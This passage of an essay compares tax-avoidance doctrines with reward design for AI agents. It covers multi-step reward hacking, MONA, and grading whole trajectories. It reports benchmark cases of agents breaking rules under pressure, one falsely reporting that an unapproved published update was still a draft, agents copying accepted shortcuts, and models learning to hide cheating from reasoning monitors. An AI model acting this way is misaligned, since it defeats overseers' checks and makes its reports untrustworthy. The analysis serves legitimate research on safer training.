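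Each scenario has two versions: one in which the model is told it must achieve the result, and one in which it is told only that a good result matters. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on both versions, and four language models scored the full record of each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a deliberate violation. The table gives the share of runs with a violation for five of the 12 models.

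| Model | Result encouraged | Result demanded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

The agent committed a violation in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal paper, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal from similar data. When Grok 4.20 later judged its own runs, it condemned 46 of the 49 in which it had broken the rules, so ignorance does not explain much of the misconduct.

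Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Five of the nine model families improved, but each improvement was small enough to be chance. No person checked the AI judges' scores. Claude had no failures, but it was tested on only 40 scenarios, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The newest models in the test date from spring 2026.

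A larger test in November 2026 covered 53,100 runs by 12 models on 100 everyday workplace tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). The agent produced a correct result in 26,151 runs, but in 2,589 of those it also broke a safeguard. An outcome reward that checked only correctness would therefore have given full marks to those 2,589 runs, about one in ten of the successes.

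That share can be much higher when the rules and the goal conflict. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that an agent cannot finish without breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that still needs a second signature. A program checks whether the agent met the goal in full. A trainer who used that check as an outcome reward would reward only the agents that broke the rule and give nothing to an agent that stopped and reported the missing signature.

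Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, including recent ones such as GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and varied how hard the software pushed the agent to finish. Without pressure, the agents broke rules written in an internal document in 32.2% of runs. When the software applied pressure by telling them to see the task through and reminding them up to six times, the rate was 43.6%. When the user stated the same rules directly, the rates were 4.7% without pressure and 8.5% with it. With pressure and the rules in a document, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%.

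In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Some agents also hid what they had done. One model, gpt-oss-120b, published a status update without the required approval, which notified 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. A grader who read only the final report would have missed the violation.

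All of these benchmarks show what a reward based on the target alone would have reinforced, but because they test finished models, they do not show that outcome rewards caused the violations. *Unfinished-Bench* designs its tasks so that honest work always falls short, which means its rates do not indicate how often violations happen in ordinary office work.

Rewarded shortcuts can also spread without any training. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents faced a faulty test and were told not to bypass it. Of the agents that had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. Models differed here too, with Claude Opus 5.5 identifying the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck,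 Peters and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated businesses to run and found that financial losses also changed which tools the agents chose, often towards harmful ones.

Tax law avoids this problem because joining a taxpayer's steps settles only the tax on them. If Gregory had forged a signature to set up the Averill Corporation, a prosecutor could still have charged her with forgery, even though her plan was taxed as a single dividend. Unless the designer adds a check on the steps, an agent trained with one outcome reward gets the same reward for a finished task whether or not it forged a signature along the way.

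### Exploits that need several steps

Anyone who looked at the altered patient records could see what was wrong with that step. Other exploits have no step that looks wrong on its own. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Project Soy fits the definition, since creating untaxed earnings saved Liberty Global nothing until it sold its Belgian stake.

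In one example, researchers trained a small Gemini model on programming problems in two steps. First, the agent wrote ten tests for a program. Another language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

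After about 500 training steps, the agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. All ten tests were correct, and the program passed them. The agent's programs did badly on tests it had not written.

Suppose varied and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, and an honest program passes 80% of the varied tests. The table shows the credit for writing the tests, without the length penalty.

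| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests if the later reward counts | Credit for the tests if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward counts, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Scoring the steps did not prevent this, even though the score for the tests was accurate for what it measured.

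### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens later. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule. Trainers cut each recorded attempt into one-step attempts, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual training algorithm. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer predicts will be useful.

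Uesato and colleagues described the idea before it had a name. They considered an assistant that learns from users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could gain by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, an action that changes their preferences earns no extra reward for the change.

In the programming experiment, the overseer's approval was the score for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same rewards, and the agents' training differed only in whether the reward for the program affected how the agent learned to write tests. Over ten training runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by the separate tests. It wrote varied tests with unusual cases such as empty strings, and it solved the sorting problem by sorting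 the list.

Under MONA, trivial and reasonable tests earn the same reward, 0.1 in the table above, so the agent had no incentive to prefer either kind. It tried trivial tests at times during training, but presumably kept to reasonable ones because training did not push it away from its initial habits. A model that began with worse habits would have needed an overseer who also scored test coverage.

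### The camera and the boxes

The second experiment has longer attempts. An agent on a four-by-four grid should push one of two boxes into a hole. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can cheat by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

An honest route of 5 moves would earn 0.95 and an exploit of 15 moves would earn 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the exploit. For MONA, the team calculated the approval for each move from what an agent following the intended route would still earn afterwards. A move away from that route usually adds two moves, one out and one back, so it scores 0.02 less than the right move. The second box might later earn another 1, but that reward does not count towards the earlier move, so the detour only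 lowers the agent's score.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked these results and tried a weaker overseer. The table shows how often the agents cheated and how often they did the task as intended.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best small run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

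The first two rows use data the original team released, so they confirm the published numbers but are not a new run of the experiment. For the third row, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. This agent hardly ever cheated, but it also hardly ever succeeded, and an agent that fails at everything has little chance to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so longer training could restore either the skill or the cheating. The classifiers had also learned from examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it.

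In the original experiments, Farquhar and colleagues also tested how far ahead the agent should look by letting it count the rewards of the next few moves as well as the approval. With a longer horizon, the agent became better at the task but cheated more often. When the forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon that let it do well without cheating. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. The horizon has to be shorter than the shortest exploit, and in a real task the designer does not know how long that exploit is.

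### Where the forecast comes from

The overseer's forecast must not depend on the actual outcome. The team showed why with a simulated loan office. The agent first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the made-up data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent was not supposed to use nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it.

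The agent with ordinary training learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh applicants with the same finances. The monitor almost never flagged this, and the agent scored higher than it could have using cash flow alone. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

The team then changed the approval for writing each summary to the result a fixed copy of the model got when it made the decision from that summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the hidden signals came back, because gloomy summaries of English applications led the copy to the rewarded decision. RUDDER has the same weakness, since its predictor learns from real final rewards. Trained on the programming task, it would learn that trivial tests usually lead to full marks and would give them credit.

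An overseer who judges steps only by forecasting their results will also reject good ideas that look bad. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because a human overseer would have given it low approval. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect forecasts the agent learns the best possible behaviour, and that if the approval estimates how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Because real forecasts are imperfect, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still catch most reward hacking by watching for it.

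MONA also fails to prevent some exploits. An agent can, in a single step, write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It can learn to make a step sound better to the overseer than it is. It may also come across a blocked camera by chance and take the second box, since that reward is immediate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a short-sighted training method can still produce an agent that plans ahead by itself. MONA removes the reward for long-range schemes, but an agent may still pursue one for other reasons.

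### Opposite remedies

Splitting exploits and multi-step exploits seem to need opposite fixes, because judging more steps together protects against the first but exposes the trainer to the second. The maths model in *ScalePRM* gained reward by splitting 19 steps into 39, and a single score for the whole solution would have removed that gain. The programming agent gained because the reward for the program also counted for the tests. Scoring each step separately would have prevented this.

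The conflict is partly about two separate choices: how much of the record the judge reads and how far back rewards are credited to earlier steps. MONA restricts only the second, so its overseer can read everything the agent has done so far before approving the next step.

This also separates MONA's approval from a fixed bonus for each step. With ordinary training, a fixed bonus encourages padding, and approval could too if a trainer added it up over the attempt. Twenty harmless steps with an approval of 0.9 each would total 18, more than ten useful ones could earn. MONA only compares the actions available at one moment. A fixed bonus would raise all of them equally and change nothing, while a forecast of how much each action will help favours the one likely to help most.

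The overseer still has to penalize delay. Suppose an agent can either finish a task now or re-read a file first. If the forecast covers only whether the agent will eventually succeed, both choices get the same approval and the agent has no reason to hurry. In the grid world, a penalty of 0.01 per move was enough to make an idle move score worse than a useful one.

MONA also depends on where the designer ends each step. If the programming agent could write the tests and the program in one message, the exploit would take a single step and MONA would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can judge accurately. Smaller steps make it harder to hide an exploit within one step, but they make the agent's planning depend more on the overseer's forecasts.

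Whether to judge an agent's steps singly or as a whole depends on whether the check at the end or the forecast along the way is easier to trust. If a program's tests are sound and the agent cannot change them, the test result is better evidence than anyone's guess about a half-finished program. The result is weaker evidence if the agent writes the tests, or can reach the camera used for the check, because the agent can then influence the result.

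Judge Murphy dealt with Project Soy by judging its steps together. This would also work for an AI agent if its overseer could recognise the exploit once all the steps were in view. Judge Murphy was helped by Liberty Global's admission in court that the first three steps had no substantial purpose besides tax, but an overseer can't count on an agent to explain what its early steps were for.

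## Grading a whole trajectory: what the legal tests suggest and where they fail

A grader can judge an agent's steps together by checking only the final state (the files, database entries or answer the agent left behind) or by reading the whole trajectory as one act. Outcome rewards usually depend on the final state. Courts applying the tax doctrines consider the whole series, including the order, timing and purpose of the steps and how far each step depended on the others. They could therefore reach different results on two sales to McDonald's that both ended in cash.

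### The final state and the path to it

The best-known agent benchmarks check the final state. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop and airline, and a program compares the final database with the correct one, according to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026). WebArena, which sets tasks on websites, and SWE-bench also use programmed checks. These checks take few resources to run and give the same result every time.

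Grades based only on the outcome also miss violations and errors along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a violation. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), three leading models succeeded at similar rates on scientific tasks, from 83.9% to 89.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 2.5 errors and GPT-5.4 only 0.08.

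Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a judge misses when it cannot see the agent's steps. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure and planted one mistake in each. Four of the six kinds of mistake, such as refunding an order without first checking that the customer was eligible, left the reply to the customer exactly the same.

A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of mistake. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

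Telling the model to judge only the reply, even though it saw every step, narrowed the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs from 100 percentage points to 69. Planted mistakes are also probably easier to spot than natural ones. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13 flawed runs that a real agent produced at the same support desk.

Some newer systems grade both the final state and the path. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the delivered files, the trajectory and any required procedure all support that verdict. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes grading an app-operating agent on its individual steps as well as its whole trajectory. The grader labels a step "exploratory" if the agent was unsure and made a sensible attempt, and "ineffective" if it clicked where nothing happens or went round a short loop. This distinction matters when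 judging padding, because a step that led nowhere may still have been worth trying.

### Six changes for one fix

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for every change that passes the tests and that reviewers accept. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does something similar. It trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept or reject, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

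The agent has to fix an online shop that sometimes charges a cent too much, because its database stores prices in a format that causes rounding errors. The remedy is to store each price as a whole number of cents. The shop has not opened yet, so one change could replace the old price column in the database with a new one. The agent instead makes six changes:

1. It adds a new column for prices in cents.
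2. It makes the program write every new price to both columns.
3. It copies the existing prices into the new column.
4. It makes the program read prices from the new column.
5. It stops the program writing to the old column.
6. It deletes the old column.

Each change passes the tests, and the reviewers accept it. The agent earns 6 points if the designer rewards each change and 1 point if the designer gives a single reward for a trajectory that fixes the problem. Fixing it in one change would earn 1 point under either rule. Splitting the fix therefore earns 5 extra points under the per-change rule, although the shop ends up with the same program and database.

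The tax cases suggest three questions that a grader could ask about such a record:

- When the agent took a step, was it already committed to the later ones?
- Would the step have been worth taking without the rest?
- Does the sequence reach the same state as a direct route while earning more?

The question about commitment comes from the binding-commitment test and from Lord Oliver's looser requirement of practical certainty in *Craven v White*. Agents don't sign contracts, but they often write plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a program that compares an agent's plan with its actions. The program drops the parts of the plan that call for no action, then looks for an action to match each remaining part in the planned order, allowing other actions in between. If the agent had listed all six changes before making the first, the list would be good evidence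 of commitment. This check would miss an agent that wrote no plan, just as the binding-commitment test misses parties who avoid binding themselves in advance.

Unlike courts, trainers can also rerun the agent 20 times from the moment after change 1 and count how often it makes change 2. If it does so 19 times, the later step was practically certain. This works only where the trainer can restore the situation, and it adds a lot of computation.

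The question of whether a step is worth anything on its own comes from the interdependence test. For code, a trainer can often answer it by installing one change without the others and running the shop. After the first three changes, customers still pay the wrong price, because the program does not read the new column until change 4. Changes 5 and 6 only tidy up, and without change 4 they would break the shop. None of the six is worth having alone. This evidence is fairly objective, like the market price of the warrants in the Reddings' case.

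The question about a direct route resembles the comparison that Fratrič and colleagues made between tax plans. The grader calculates

excess = reward for the actual route − reward for the most direct safe route,

which here is 6 − 1 = 5. Code is unusually convenient for this, because combining the six changes into one gives exactly the same final program. The grader only has to decide whether the single change would have been safe to install. It should compare the rewards and not insist that the agent follow the direct route. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns developers that a model may solve a complex task in an unexpected but correct way, and advises them not to enforce a fixed sequence of tools.

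### The same changes in an open shop

Suppose the shop is open and runs on several servers, which receive new software one after another. For a few minutes, the old and new versions run side by side. If a single change replaced the price column, the old version would query a column that no longer existed, and some customers could not pay. The six changes avoid this because both versions can work with the same database at each stage. A careful engineer would split the change in much the same way.

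Or suppose the overcharging comes from six unrelated rounding mistakes, in the basket, the invoices, the refunds and three other places, and the agent fixes each in a separate change. The table compares the three cases.

| | One fix, shop not yet open | One fix, shop open | Six unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per accepted change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward per trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Committed to the later changes? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it planned them all |
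| Is each change worth making alone? | No | No | Yes |
| Per-change reward for the most direct safe route | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Excess over that route | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Number of fixes delivered | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The two simple rewards don't distinguish these cases, since one always gives 6 and the other always gives 1. The grader has to use two of the questions together. Asking whether each change is worth making alone identifies the six unrelated mistakes, which should earn the agent 6 points. Asking about a direct route then shows that the agent had no need to split the fix in the closed shop but had good reason to split it in the open one.

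A grader that asked only one of the two questions would get some cases wrong. If it checked only for a route that used fewer points, it would wrongly flag the agent that corrected six mistakes for splitting, because that agent could have put them all in one change for 1 point. If it checked only whether each change stood alone, it would treat the open and closed shops the same.

The question about commitment helps least. An agent that lists all six mistakes before it starts is committed to correcting them, but it still makes six fixes. A designer who copied the American end-result test would give the agent too little reward because it planned ahead.

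In the open shop, the agent has delivered one fix and should earn 1 point, with no deduction for the five extra changes. Some designers might penalize changes to discourage clutter, but a fair penalty would apply only to changes beyond those the direct safe route requires. A penalty of 0.05 on all six changes would reduce the score for the safe route to 0.70. A penalty of 0.20 would reduce it to −0.20, and the agent would do better to leave the shop broken.

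Giving a single reward for the whole fix can also encourage an agent to submit one large change, which is harder to review than several small ones. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of small changes and 80% of large ones, and one rejection ends the attempt. Six small changes would then all be accepted 74% of the time, so the agent would earn slightly more reward on average by submitting one large change.

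Models do find such gaps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. Their coding model, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward.

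### How well people and models read long records

People are fairly reliable at reading agents' records, but slow. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites. When a second expert reviewed a subset, the two agreed on whether the attempt had succeeded 89.3% of the time. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people marked 841 errors in 148 long records of agents that searched for information or repaired software, taking 30 to 40 minutes per record. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled every step of agents operating desktop programs, which took 5 to 20 hours per task.

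Models were poor judges of trajectories in 2025. When the most precise judge in *AgentRewardBench* called an attempt successful, it was wrong three times in ten. The websites' own programmed checks were wrong only about one time in six, but they missed 44% of the real successes. One judge, GPT-4o mini, also had to report side effects, and only about 7% of its reports were correct. On *TRAIL*, the best model identified both the place and the kind of 18% of the errors in search tasks and 5% in programming tasks. Scores fell as the records got longer.

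The newest figures come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). In its system, one model looks up small pieces of the record and makes claims about them, and a separate check compares each claim with its source before the claim can count towards a verdict. The table shows the share of errors in the *TRAIL* records that each judge both located and named correctly.

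| Judge | Search tasks | Programming tasks | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reading (2025) | 18% | 5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one reading | 22% | 4% | $2.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, claims checked | 40% | 7% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, claims checked | 44% | 10% | $5.68 |

The 2025 figures are not strictly comparable, because Sanayei and colleagues used their own method to match error locations. Even so, the newer model gained little by itself, while looking up and checking the evidence roughly doubled its scores. Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per record. The best of these judges costs a little under half that but misses most of the errors.

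The same system did far better when given specific questions. On 100 office-assistant tasks with about 26 criteria each, such as whether the agent had consulted a particular bank account before reporting a total, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. In a smaller comparison, its score dropped by 0.15 when it could see only the final state. People disagreed with it on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. Tax judges have the same difficulty. In Project Soy, the parties largely agreed on the facts and argued over what the statute meant.

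The designer will therefore probably get a better answer by asking the model whether the shop still charged the wrong price after change 3 than by asking what is wrong with the record.

A judge's reliability also depends on the size of the unit it grades. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the best model judge agreed with people almost as well as a second person did on whether an agent had completed each part of a task, scoring 94.1 against 95.6. On single steps it scored 82.0 against 95.4. It was especially weak at judging whether a step had made any progress, which a grader needs to know to detect padding, scoring 74.7 against 94.1. Padding does occur in these records. Claude Opus 5 finished every part of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

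LLM judges can also reintroduce the incentive to pad. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a bias in which a model comparing two trajectories prefers the longer one even if the extra steps add nothing. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent could gain by padding even though the designer gave only one reward per trajectory. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in training experiments, differences in judge quality carried over to the agents that learned from the judges.

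### Thousands of verdicts without a hearing

Intention is the hardest part of the legal tests to copy. The U.S. Tax Court inferred Jack Penrod's intentions partly from dated letters, a loan agreement and sums in his diary. An agent's record may contain its reasoning, but Mohammadi notes that this may not reflect how the agent reached its decisions. Sanayei and colleagues add that models trained against monitors of their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of cheating. For example, if a trainer reduced the reward whenever the agent wrote that six changes would earn more than one, the agent might stop writing this but still split its work.

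Asking whether a change is worth making alone avoids this problem, because the answer depends on the code and not on what the agent wrote. A trainer can also look for purpose across many runs. If a model trained with per-change rewards makes six changes per fix, and the same model trained with one reward per fix makes one or two, the reward explains the splitting. This comparison is weak evidence about any single run, but a trainer can correct the reward rule without establishing the purpose behind a particular run.

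Hindsight can also mislead a grader, because a step that turned out to be useless may have been sensible to try. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge sees only what the agent could see when it took the step, much as the judges in *Craven v White* disregarded later events. But a grader restricted in this way cannot notice that a harmless early step was preparation for a later exploit, so it needs to read the record twice, once as the agent saw it and once as a whole.

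Courts also have more time. A tax case may take years, and lawyers for each side look for weaknesses in the other's account. One pass through DeepSWE's training tasks, with eight attempts at each, produces about 36,000 records. People would need 18,000 to 24,000 hours to read them, at 30 to 40 minutes per record. Sanayei and colleagues' best judge would cost about $205,000, at $5.68 per record, and nobody would argue the agent's side. Running the tests on the finished code costs very little by comparison.

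Repetition also makes small errors profitable. Suppose the designer pays for each separate fix and the grader joins changes that belong together. With probability q, the grader mistakes one fix in n pieces for n fixes and pays n points. Otherwise, it pays 1 point minus a penalty p for splitting. Splitting stops paying only when

(1 − q)(1 − p) + qn ≤ 1, which means p ≥ q(n − 1)/(1 − q).

If the grader recognizes a split fix as one fix 95% of the time and there is no penalty for splitting, an agent that cuts a fix into six pieces earns 1.25 points on average instead of 1. A taxpayer who tries such a plan once is gambling, but an agent in training tries it many times and collects the average. To remove the gain, the penalty would have to be about 0.26 points each time the grader catches the split. With 20 pieces and the same error rate, it would have to be the full point.

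This is one reason to add a penalty to joining the steps, as Congress did with the economic substance doctrine. Joining alone leaves an agent caught splitting its steps no worse off than if it had taken the direct route. But a penalty would also punish the engineer-like agent in the open shop whenever the grader wrongly thinks a single change would have been safe.

The formula assumes that errors occur at random, but graders tend to repeat the same errors. One kind of mistake that Mohammadi planted was an invented promise, such as the agent telling the customer it had cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The step-checking judge caught one version, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three versions only once in 42 appearances. Training against this judge would soon eliminate the vouchers but might not reduce the other invented promises.

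Repeated readings do not help much when they share a blind spot. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three readings, and all three had missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of finding the decisive mistake in a long record, a vote over 40 readings reached 29.6% accuracy. A method designed for the task named the mistake itself or one of the three steps before it 50.2% of the time, using slightly less computation than the vote.

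A human audit would be a better use of the money. Reading a random 1% of the 36,000 records would take 180 to 240 hours. The auditors might find the surviving promises, and the designer could then write a specific question about each one.

### Where a trajectory ends

So far the six changes have belonged to one attempt. If the agent works on the shop for six days and earns a point for each successful session, it can again gain by splitting its work, even though the designer grades whole trajectories. Making sessions longer doesn't solve this, because the agent can still split work between sessions, just as a depositor can spread cash over several days when a rule adds up deposits one day at a time.

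The designer could instead group the work by task, so that every session on the same reported fault shares one reward. The agent then can't gain by stopping and starting, but somebody has to decide when the task is over. Like Justice Harlan in the Gordons' case, trainers have a reason to decide this early, because an agent learns nothing from a reward it hasn't received.

Jackson and colleagues report that most users currently react to Composer's suggestions within an hour. They expect this delay to grow as agents work for hours in the background, with users judging complete results less often but more clearly. They also release a new version of the model as often as every five hours, so a fix that takes six days could begin with one version and end with another. It would then be unclear whether "the agent" was committed to change 6 when it made change 1, though the question of whether change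 1 was worth making alone would still have an obvious answer.

One partial solution is to measure results that last beyond the session. Cursor tracks whether an agent's edits remain in the user's code. A reward based on that would favour work that nobody had to undo, but if it counted surviving edits, six small edits would still earn more than one large one.

The same problem arises when several agents share the work. Suppose a manager agent gives each of the six changes to a different worker. Each worker's trajectory contains a single accepted change, so a grader that reads them separately finds nothing unusual and awards 6 points. Bowater's use of five companies worked similarly. Liberty Global also spread its plan over several companies, but the court judged their steps together.

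For agents, this means giving the grader one combined record. The *TRAIL* records of search tasks already have this form, since a manager agent directs others that search. The question about commitment then applies to the manager, which has the plan, but not to a worker that received only one small job. If every worker earns the full reward of one point for a successful fix, the manager can raise the total by adding an idle seventh worker. If the workers share one point, the total stays the same, but the idle worker gets a seventh of the point unless the grader can identify which workers contributed.

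A rule that joins all related work into one trajectory would go too far, because nearly every change to a program depends on earlier ones. *OSWorld-Pro* uses dependence to define a single long task, leaving out tasks whose parts do not depend on earlier parts. This test works for choosing tasks, but as a general boundary it would make a program's whole history one trajectory.

The interdependence test is usefully limited here, because it depends only on whether the earlier step needed the later one, not the reverse. Suppose one agent builds the shop's refund page in March and another adds a search box to it in June. The search box depends on the page, but the page was worth building without the search box, so the two agents should have separate rewards. Change 1 in the shop, an empty column that no program reads, has no value on its own, so it belongs with change 4 however many days or agents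 come between them.
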